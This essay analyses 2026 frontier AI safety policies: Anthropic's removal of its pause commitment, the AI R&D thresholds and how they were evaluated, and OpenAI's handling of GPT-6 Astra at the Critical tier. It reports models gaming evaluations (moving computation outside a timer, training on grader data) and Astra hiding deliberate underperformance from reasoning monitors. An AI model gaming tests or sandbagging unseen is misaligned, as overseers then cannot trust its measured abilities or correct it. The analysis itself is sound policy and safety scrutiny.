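The 2026 policy has no threshold for self-replication and no checkpoint. The closest equivalent is a row labelled "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" in version 3.0 and "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" in version 3.4. It covers models that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive systems and some capacity to act on their own and in secret. The typical case is a model used inside an AI company, where it could tamper with the training of its successors. The row now covers the concern about models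 with their own goals, which was previously part of AI R&D-4. It is an improvement in that it depends on how a company uses a model as well as on what the model can do. But the company's own plan for the row is to describe the situation in its risk reports, and the company says it expects, but cannot guarantee, that it will be able to argue that sabotage will not happen.

OpenAI took a similar route. Its 2023 framework scored models on "Model Autonomy", so a model could in principle have become too autonomous for OpenAI to develop further. In 2025, OpenAI split this category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and self-replication. Self-improvement remained a tracked category, with High and Critical levels. The other two became "research categories", which have no levels, because OpenAI thought the threat models for them were not mature enough. The listed response to self-replication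 is to turn it back into a tracked category. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category.

That arrangement had some effect in 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* gave the model's cyber capabilities and its "ability to act autonomously" together as the reason for safeguards on internal use. But a model that could act alone for weeks and had no special skill in biology, hacking or AI research would still fall below all of OpenAI's thresholds.

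### How Anthropic decides

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 capability threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer included the threshold.

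There is some truth to the view that Anthropic removed a threshold just as it was about to cross it, but a positive finding would have required little more of the company than it was already doing. It was already applying ASL-3 security to its leading models. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, which covered most of what AI R&D-4 required. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the finding. The change did remove the formal step between ordinary models and the very high threshold that remained.

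Claude Mythos Preview, in April, was the first big test of the new definition. The system card from Anthropic covers task scores, a staff survey and worked examples of the model falling short of human researchers. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's results, gives the scores:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel (a small program that runs on an AI chip) | 252× | 190× | 399× |
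| Forecasting a time series (error; lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Speeding up the training of a language model (average) | 17× | 34× | 52× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot (highest score) | 19.48 | 20.96 | 30.87 |
| Writing a compiler for a new language (tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every automated research task, so the suite was saturated. Once a model has passed the human mark, a higher score does not help decide whether it could replace a research department. The suite did not rank earlier models very well either. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5 on three of the five tasks.

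A 399-fold speed-up means that one program ran 399 times faster than the version the model started with. It does not measure how much faster Anthropic's research went. Some of the attempts were fraudulent. In one, the model found a function call that the timer did not cover and moved all the computation there. In another, it found the data that the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these trials from the scores.

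Anthropic also asked 18 of its staff about the model, and one thought it could already do the job of an entry-level researcher or engineer. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, the result would be compatible with anything from under 1% to about 27% of the research staff agreeing. The question also matched the threshold that Anthropic had just abolished. The substitution test in force by then covered the entire research staff, including senior people, so even a unanimous yes about entry-level work would not have met it.

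Anthropic's main stated reason for its finding was staff experience, not the scores or the survey. Staff had used the model heavily in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. This is probably better evidence than any of the benchmarks, but only Anthropic has it.

The acceleration test was a closer call. Mythos Preview had improved on its predecessors by more than the earlier trend predicted, which is roughly what the threshold is meant to detect. Anthropic determined that the extra gains came from causes other than AI-accelerated research. It added that several claims staff made in the first weeks of large gains from the model had not held up. The finding therefore depended on what had caused the improvement, which the public could not check. According to *Section 2*, Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for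 any earlier model.

Later findings have been firmer in tone. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was about as capable at AI research as Mythos 5 but was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers and did not meet the acceleration test. In September, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.1 as low. It placed the model well below its human researchers, and said that the acceleration from the model was in line with existing trends and that METR's testing was consistent with this.

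METR has access to more evidence than the public does. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic supplied an internal critique of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and its staff survey questions, along with details of how it followed up on the answers. This is the right sort of evidence for the acceleration test because it lets a reviewer check whether the survey questions were leading and how many enthusiastic answers staff stood by when asked again.

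Critics are still not satisfied. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) noted that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, its first model since METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disputed Anthropic's treatment of automated research under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

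### How OpenAI tested Astra

OpenAI has had the same trouble with its benchmarks. It evaluated GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, using self-improvement tests that it had introduced only one model earlier. Models had nearly perfect scores on one of the old tests. Another contained problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions, which made its results hard to interpret.

The most informative of the new tests uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41), which OpenAI reported was below its "indicative threshold" for High.

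OpenAI was right to test models on its own work, but 41 problems give only a coarse measure. Each bug is worth about 2.4 percentage points, and a score of 32 out of 41 has a statistical uncertainty range of about 63% to 88%. If a threshold fell within that range, testing on another 41 bugs could give a different answer. The comparison with people is also less fair than it looks, because OpenAI chose bugs that its researchers had fixed, which automatically makes the human score 100%. A mid-career engineer given all 41 bugs, in experiments that someone else had built, would surely miss a few.

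The other tests are further from the definition. In one, the model has to speed up the training of a small language model on a single high-end chip. The best human solution cuts the training time by 72%, and Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautioned that success on such a small setup does not show that a model could design and run training at the frontier. In another test, the model has five hours to turn a raw open-source model into a useful one, while a second model checks for cheating. Another test is a set of 72 data-science competitions. OpenAI had just refreshed the set and already described it as closer to saturation than the original version.

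OpenAI defined High by a model's impact on its researchers, but all five tests measure what the model does by itself on a fixed problem. A model could fail a fifth of the debugging tasks and still make every researcher far more productive. It could also pass them all and make little difference, if researchers spent most of their time waiting for computing power.

Test scores also depend on the model trying its best. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without being detected by the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI has not caught Astra doing this unprompted, and overall found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules. Under OpenAI's framework, the remedy for a model that might hold back is to find a better way to draw out its abilities or to assume a cautious upper bound for its score. Either would be sensible here, because a low score is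 weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability when the model can hide what it can do.

### Measurements from outside

Outsiders can test models on parts of AI research without access to a company's records. METR has measured the length of tasks that models can complete and how much useful work they do for a given cost.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR put the longest horizon at about an hour in March 2025. It found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months over 2024 and early 2025. At the faster rate, models would have reached eight hours, the upper end of Anthropic's old checkpoint, by March 2026. That fits Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could no longer easily rule out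 that a model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. METR has since estimated horizons for Claude models up to Opus 4.6, and it considered those estimates in its review of Anthropic's risk report.

METR has also compared costs, which is relevant because Anthropic's substitution test allows a model to cost up to five times as much as the people it replaces. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the level of spending beyond which an AI agent is less cost-effective than a person on the same problem. METR tested models on a public contest in which people try to speed up the training of a small language model. People have found improvements of about 1% for an estimated $2,500 each. METR gave six models up to $10,000 of computing each. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved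 improvements of 1% to 1.5%, which put their expenditure horizons in the low thousands of dollars. The better models were therefore good value for a small improvement, but they came nowhere near replacing the people who made all the others, whose total effort was worth about $250,000. METR had not tested the newest models.

Both measures give the model a fixed goal and a way of scoring it. Neither tests whether the model can choose which questions are worth the computing power or interpret noisy results, which a researcher also has to do.

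### Whether anyone could rule the thresholds in or out

An outsider can conclude from this evidence that the models METR tested do not meet the most extreme conditions. A model that stops being worth its cost after a few thousand dollars of work on a small contest could not replace Anthropic's research staff, and it is not the superhuman research scientist that OpenAI describes. Anthropic's statements about substitution are consistent with this conclusion.

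That conclusion may not last long. METR's contest results stop at GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and both companies have since released stronger models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. So current models can do some original research, but these examples don't show whether they could run AI research, where results are noisy and expensive. Outside testers will also struggle to keep up. If horizons go on doubling every four months, then by the time a study that takes six months to design and run is finished, the newest models will handle tasks about three times as long as the models it tested could.

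The evidence does not settle whether Astra has reached OpenAI's High level. That level refers to a mid-career research engineer, who mostly does engineering, and much of the evidence on engineering favours the models. Astra solved about four in five of the bugs that had taken experienced OpenAI researchers hours to days, and in METR's contest the older GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made improvements about as large as those people make. A reasonable outsider could conclude that Astra had reached High. OpenAI's own threshold for the bug test suggests that it had not, and people inside the company may well have better reasons for doubt, since an assistant who writes excellent code but sometimes cheats needs a good deal of supervision. But the definition does not say how much supervision a "highly performant" assistant may need. Anthropic's entry-level researcher threshold would leave the same uncertainty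 if it still existed.

The acceleration tests are the hardest because two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the answer if they use different baselines. For example, if METR's time horizons began to double every three and a half months, progress on this measure would be twice as fast as the trend since 2019, but only about a seventh faster than the trend of 2024 and early 2025.

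Anthropic's test concerns AI capabilities as a whole, not just time horizons, but any measure requires the same choice of baseline. Since July, Anthropic's policy has pointed to the faster baseline, because it requires progress to be twice as fast as the best extended rate from before AI contributed significantly to the research. Anthropic decides whether 2024 belongs to that period, which is debatable because programmers at AI companies were already using AI to write code.

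## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic's policy was not to train or release a model whose dangers it could not contain. Anthropic now promises a delay only for models over its AI R&D threshold, and only if its rivals are either far behind or all taking strong precautions. Defenders of the change think the old promise was unworkable. Critics think Anthropic benefited from the promise for more than two years and withdrew it before it could force a pause.

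### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's earlier commitment covered both training and deployment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI, quotes Anthropic's description of its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Because the policy allowed interim measures at ASL-3, a delay in safeguards at that level could have paused training without taking existing models out of use.

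The commitment also had an exception, which Anthropic later broadened. Under version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the version 2 clause, under which Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

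There is no public record of Anthropic coming close to a pause under these rules. In reviewing its first year, Anthropic admitted to small lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and omitting some basic prompting techniques from others. The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a better candidate for a near-pause. If Anthropic could not have met the insider-security requirement it dropped eight days before the release, it avoided the pause clause by changing the standard. The doubts about Opus 4.6 in February 2026 came no closer to a pause, since Anthropic already met most of the AI R&D-4 requirements.

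### What Anthropic put in its place

The core of version 3.0 is a table of capability thresholds. Beside each one, Anthropic set out what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, and then what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It calls the second set recommendations and "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two sets differ most for models that can automate AI research:

| Concern | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the whole industry |
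|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers | A strong argument that not even a leading state could do catastrophic harm with a stolen model, probably with security at about RAND SL4 |
| Misuse by outsiders | Internal jailbreak-hunting that beats the bug bounty programme | A strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably |
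| Misuse by insiders | Logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for signs of trouble | Controls that hold against any employee, including the chief executive |
| Models with goals of their own | Systematic assessments of the model's behaviour, including study of its internal workings | A strong argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own |

Anthropic's plan mostly lists work to do, while the recommendations describe results that a developer should be able to demonstrate, so Anthropic could complete its plan and still be unable to make any of the recommended arguments. Williams and Freund add that because Anthropic removed the old pause language, it is unclear whether the company would stop even if it failed to carry out its plan.

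The details of that plan are in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its progress openly. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two goals by launching the security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both were easier than achieving the security that the projects are meant to explore. In October it added another goal, a policy framework on the pace of AI development due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

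Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks, and must admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight claims and includes Claude's review of the assessment. That review may be useful, but Anthropic warns in its own recommendations that a model capable of automating research might manipulate the evidence about its safety.

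The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and decide whether development and release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. They must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case depends heavily on a marginal risk argument, which is that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

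External review is required only when a report covers a model over the AI R&D threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. Someone at Anthropic or on the Trust must decide that both conditions are met before any outsider has to be involved. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees an almost complete text, and may publish criticism of the company's conduct.

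### The remaining promises to delay

Anthropic put its remaining promises to delay in Appendix A, which deals with competitors. In that appendix, a "highly capable" model means one over the AI R&D threshold.

| Situation | What must be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
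| Competitors have strong protections | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying development and deployment as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and that it could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

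This table leaves out the most likely situation, in which Anthropic is in a close race and at least one serious rival is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay anything in that case. Nor has it promised to delay a model because of its weapons capabilities alone. The promises would cover a model that could replace the world's leading bioweapons specialists only if the model was also over the AI R&D threshold.

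Anthropic's promise to pause when it leads also weakens during a pause, because its lead shrinks. If Anthropic were four months ahead and needed a year to finish its safety work, its rivals would catch up after about four months, and Anthropic could resume development with the work unfinished.

The appendix does not specify who decides whether these conditions are met. Under the rest of the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer settles questions of interpretation, and that officer and the chief executive make the final decisions on development and deployment. They would need "clear" or "strong" evidence about their rivals' unreleased models and safety work, most of which is secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether one of the situations applies.

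### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic argued that the public is exposed to every developer's models, so it would still face dangerous ones if Anthropic stopped to build better protections while others carried on without them. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. The world could then end up less safe than if Anthropic had continued. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

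Anthropic gave other reasons when it announced the change. It said its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" in which tests could show neither that biological risk was low nor that it was high, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. It also said that federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest protections. For example, it cited RAND's view that SL5, the top level of RAND's security scale, is "currently not possible". But Anthropic itself recommends less than SL5, as the most demanding rows of its own table call for roughly SL4.

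Anthropic also said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Critics of undefined tiers had feared that a company would write such easy definitions. Anthropic deserves some credit for not doing so, but it had the option only because it had left those levels undefined.

The argument against pausing is strongest for a company in a close race. A developer far ahead can stop without losing its place, as Anthropic accepts in Appendix A, and one far behind does not set the pace. In April 2026 Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead, but in METR's contest to speed up training, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about equally well. If the lead is only a few months, a year's pause would lose it. A short pause would lose much less ground. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles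 every four months, a model six weeks newer can handle tasks only about a quarter longer.

It is harder to judge whether a pause would influence rivals. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies built classifiers like its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), credits recruitment for much of this influence. He asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and says that those companies then take more interest in that practice. But adopting a framework or a classifier is a relatively small burden for a rival, while copying a pause would mean giving up the chance to overtake the company that paused.

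Williams and Freund argue that a pause would be a credible sign that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and could prompt governments to act on the collective problem. They expect much less reaction to a Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies a release. Their view was still untested when Anthropic dropped its commitment.

The collective problem was already well known in 2023. METR's original proposal and Anthropic's emergency clause both allowed for reckless rivals. Anthropic says it recognised at the time that it probably could not build the strongest protections alone, and hoped governments would be helping by the time it needed them. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, said the company had misjudged what the environment would look like. The pause commitment therefore relied partly on government help, and Anthropic did not make that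 clear when it made the commitment.

Anthropic also kept publishing the commitment after its staff had begun to discuss replacing it. Drake Thomas, another employee, recalled that staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3 by January 2025. Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 that spring with the commitment still in them. The discussion did not mean that Anthropic had decided to make the change, and according to Mowshowitz the board approved it only shortly before the announcement. But anyone relying on those versions would have wanted to know that a replacement was being discussed.

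### The reaction

Much of the anger was about how Anthropic's staff had described the old policy. In an online discussion that Mowshowitz reproduces, a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Some had told him they were prepared to pause if they could not keep out state-backed hackers.

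Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that Anthropic had benefited from this impression because it helped the company dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and promote voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas accepted part of this, saying that presenting the commitments as ironclad had shown "pretty poor judgement" and that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disagreed about regulation, saying the commitments were meant to show governments a model they could write into law.

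In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky answered the charge of bad faith. He had led the rewrite and was not at Anthropic when it made the original promise. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the promise was binding.

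The rewrite did more than invoke the old policy's exception, though Karnofsky is right about the wording. Under version 2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones. Now Anthropic can be the first to do so. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline, from strict safeguards that Anthropic would relax if others were lax to weaker ones that it would strengthen if others were careful or far behind. The change matters most when Anthropic knows little about its rivals, because it would previously have kept the strict safeguards and now makes no promise to delay.

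Even so, few critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company to be held accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz also preferred that Anthropic withdraw the commitment openly rather than quietly break it just before a release. But he objected that people can no longer rely on anything Anthropic calls a commitment, including the promises in the new policy.

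Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later accepted it. They saw only two alternatives, both of which involved keeping the promise. When the time came, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or it could have used the exit. Relying on the exit would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added. The old rule had a similar problem with thresholds, because a company that must pause when a model crosses a threshold has a reason to avoid finding that one has been crossed. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, so they did not think much had been lost.

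They still thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a requirement that the board consent before it released models above a certain level. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing anything like the Risk Reports in return. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

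### From April to November 2026

None of Anthropic's four later revisions restored the commitment. In version 3.1, the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that Appendix A does not cover. Anthropic called this a clarification, which is accurate, since any company is free to pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 did not change the rules on delay.

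Version 3.4, in July, indirectly affected both promises to delay by making Anthropic's AI R&D threshold harder to meet. Both promises depend on that threshold, as does compulsory external review. Anthropic also stopped giving the unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now guarantees them to at least 200 employees, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions. In February, it had counted on a large number of employees to object if the public version left out too much. But it now has to disclose every redaction.

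METR then examined part of the August Risk Report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the private version that the factor was 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Without METR, the public would not have known how close the models were to the threshold. The public still cannot check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D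 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers move faster.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It decided this "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and Anthropic has not said which models it means or when it expects them.

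Under version 2.2, a comparable finding would have obliged Anthropic to publish the missing ASL-4 security standard and meet it before training those models, unless it used its competitor clause. Under version 3.4, the finding leads to the research, logging and testing in Anthropic's own plan, and would lead to a delay only if Anthropic also had the required evidence about its rivals. Supporters of the rewrite can say that Anthropic was more candid about the threshold once meeting it no longer meant a pause. The same event also supports the critics, because Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold only after removing most of the consequences.

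The finding also intensified a dispute about Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had interpreted the company's October prospectus as a plan to automate its own research, with a warning that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the removal of the pause commitment. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

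In his essay of 30 November, Amodei defended Anthropic against the charge of racing. He wrote that the company aimed to show that responsible practices are possible, not to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that it had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He still considered a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, without saying what evidence would convince it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that by racing to the front Anthropic pushes its rivals to race too, and that Amodei admits the company could influence them from second place.

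On the same day, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the delay as a pause in general release, so it was not a pause in training. Amodei presented Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary, which fits the sentence added in version 3.1 better than either promise in Appendix A.

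The delay shows that Anthropic can hold back a model without a rule requiring it to, but it is weak evidence that the company would accept a serious loss. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and doing so significantly hurt the company. Six weeks is probably too short to count, but Amodei said he could extend the delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

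## OpenAI's Critical tier and the Astra model

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before any model had triggered it. OpenAI still had such a commitment in August 2026, when its staff could no longer rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top tier of its framework. OpenAI's obligations at that point depend on one instruction in a table from April 2025, and on a safety standard that the instruction mentions but OpenAI had not written.

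### The clause and its predecessor

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists a response to each threshold. For High models, it refers readers to an appendix of example safeguards, which covers only that level. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three areas OpenAI tracks (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), the company is to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI treated the two levels differently because a High model makes existing dangers more likely, while a Critical model could create unprecedented ones.

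In section 4.4 of its framework, which covers models that have reached Critical or are forecast to, OpenAI wrote that it had no such model and that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". This forecast was weaker than a promise, but it gave readers reason to think OpenAI would write the missing standard before it had a Critical model.

OpenAI worded the halt clause loosely. Taken literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if it has not built them. Another rule, however, requires a Critical model to have sufficient safeguards during development. OpenAI did not say whether "further development" includes the model's successors, or whether staff may keep training a model to make it safer. Nor did it require the safeguard standard to be public or to apply to more than one model.

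OpenAI's 2023 version was more explicit on some of these points. In the table below, a "hardened" system is one its makers have strengthened against attack.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First test for Critical in cybersecurity | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", without human help | The model does so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
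| Second test | The model devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal | The same |
| When development stops | The model is at Critical, or forecast to be, and mitigations do not bring the risk down to High | The model is at Critical and OpenAI has not specified a Critical standard |
| Work that may continue | Work that improves safety | Not stated |
| When OpenAI may release the model | The risk after mitigation is medium or below | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
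| Outside checks | Audits by qualified third parties | Third-party tests where OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible |

The older text was stricter in most respects. OpenAI had to have mitigations in place by the time a model reached Critical. It also wanted "dependable evidence" that such a model would not start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

The weak point of OpenAI's earlier framework was how it measured safeguards. OpenAI planned to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards switched on. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this inadequate, because safeguards usually work when a tester asks directly for something harmful, but a serious attacker will try a jailbreak. In 2025 OpenAI switched to assessing each safeguard separately. The critique found the new version clearer, and better on the danger of a model acting against its developer's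 intentions, but objected that OpenAI had not said how sure it needed to be that the safeguards worked. The requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk could apply to any dangerous model, so it doesn't establish what Critical requires beyond High.

The 2025 version made the first cybersecurity test for the Critical tier easier to meet. The old wording required a model to exploit flaws in all software, which hardly any model could do, so a company hoping never to declare a model Critical would have had reason to keep that wording.

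Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* called the new rules "a rather large retreat on the commitments". He thought little had changed in practice at High, since OpenAI had always meant to manage that level with safeguards. But he concluded that OpenAI did not plan to stop releasing models even at Critical and would rely on safeguards there too, which is what it did with Astra.

### Who decides

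OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) makes the final decision on a model and appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Leadership can accept any remaining risk and, as under the 2023 text, can act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can still reverse a decision.

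Changes to the framework go through the same process. The people who decide whether a model is Critical therefore also decide what the Critical standard requires and whether the model meets it. The critic of the 2025 version expected the company to do "whatever leadership wants" and did not expect the advisory group or the board to object successfully. In its account of the Astra decision, OpenAI cites the advisory group's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient, but does not mention the committee.

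The framework also has a competitor clause in section 4.3 ("Marginal risk"). To invoke it, OpenAI must meet the conditions described earlier, "rigorously confirm" that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and share information showing that its own safeguards remain stronger. The critic approved of the clause because it might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, but doubted that the company would keep them stronger than the rival's.

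When OpenAI announced Astra's designation and release, it relied on its finding that the safeguards were sufficient and did not invoke section 4.3. But rivals can affect that finding too, because section 4.2 has the advisory group consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about the safeguards on other companies' models. OpenAI does not have to announce how much this affected the finding, so a careless rival could make weaker safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI invoking section 4.3.

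### From 6 August to 3 September

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, and encryption and other protections for the model's weights. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training. Staff had to pause any work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

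OpenAI described these steps as ensuring that "further development of this model happens safely and securely". The framework, however, required OpenAI to halt "further development". Axios reported that the framework required the company to "slow down" development until the right safeguards were in place, which is a milder requirement than halting it. OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

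On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* attributed the decision to models approaching or reaching thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. A significant number of research workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity were still on hold until they met the tougher security standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI still called the evidence about Astra's capability preliminary.

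On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The company said it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" while it strengthened the safeguards. Smaller-scale work had continued under stricter controls, and the largest of the paused training runs had restarted by the time of the announcement.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders.

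### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Astra was far better at offensive security than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card includes these results, the last two from Irregular, an outside security company:

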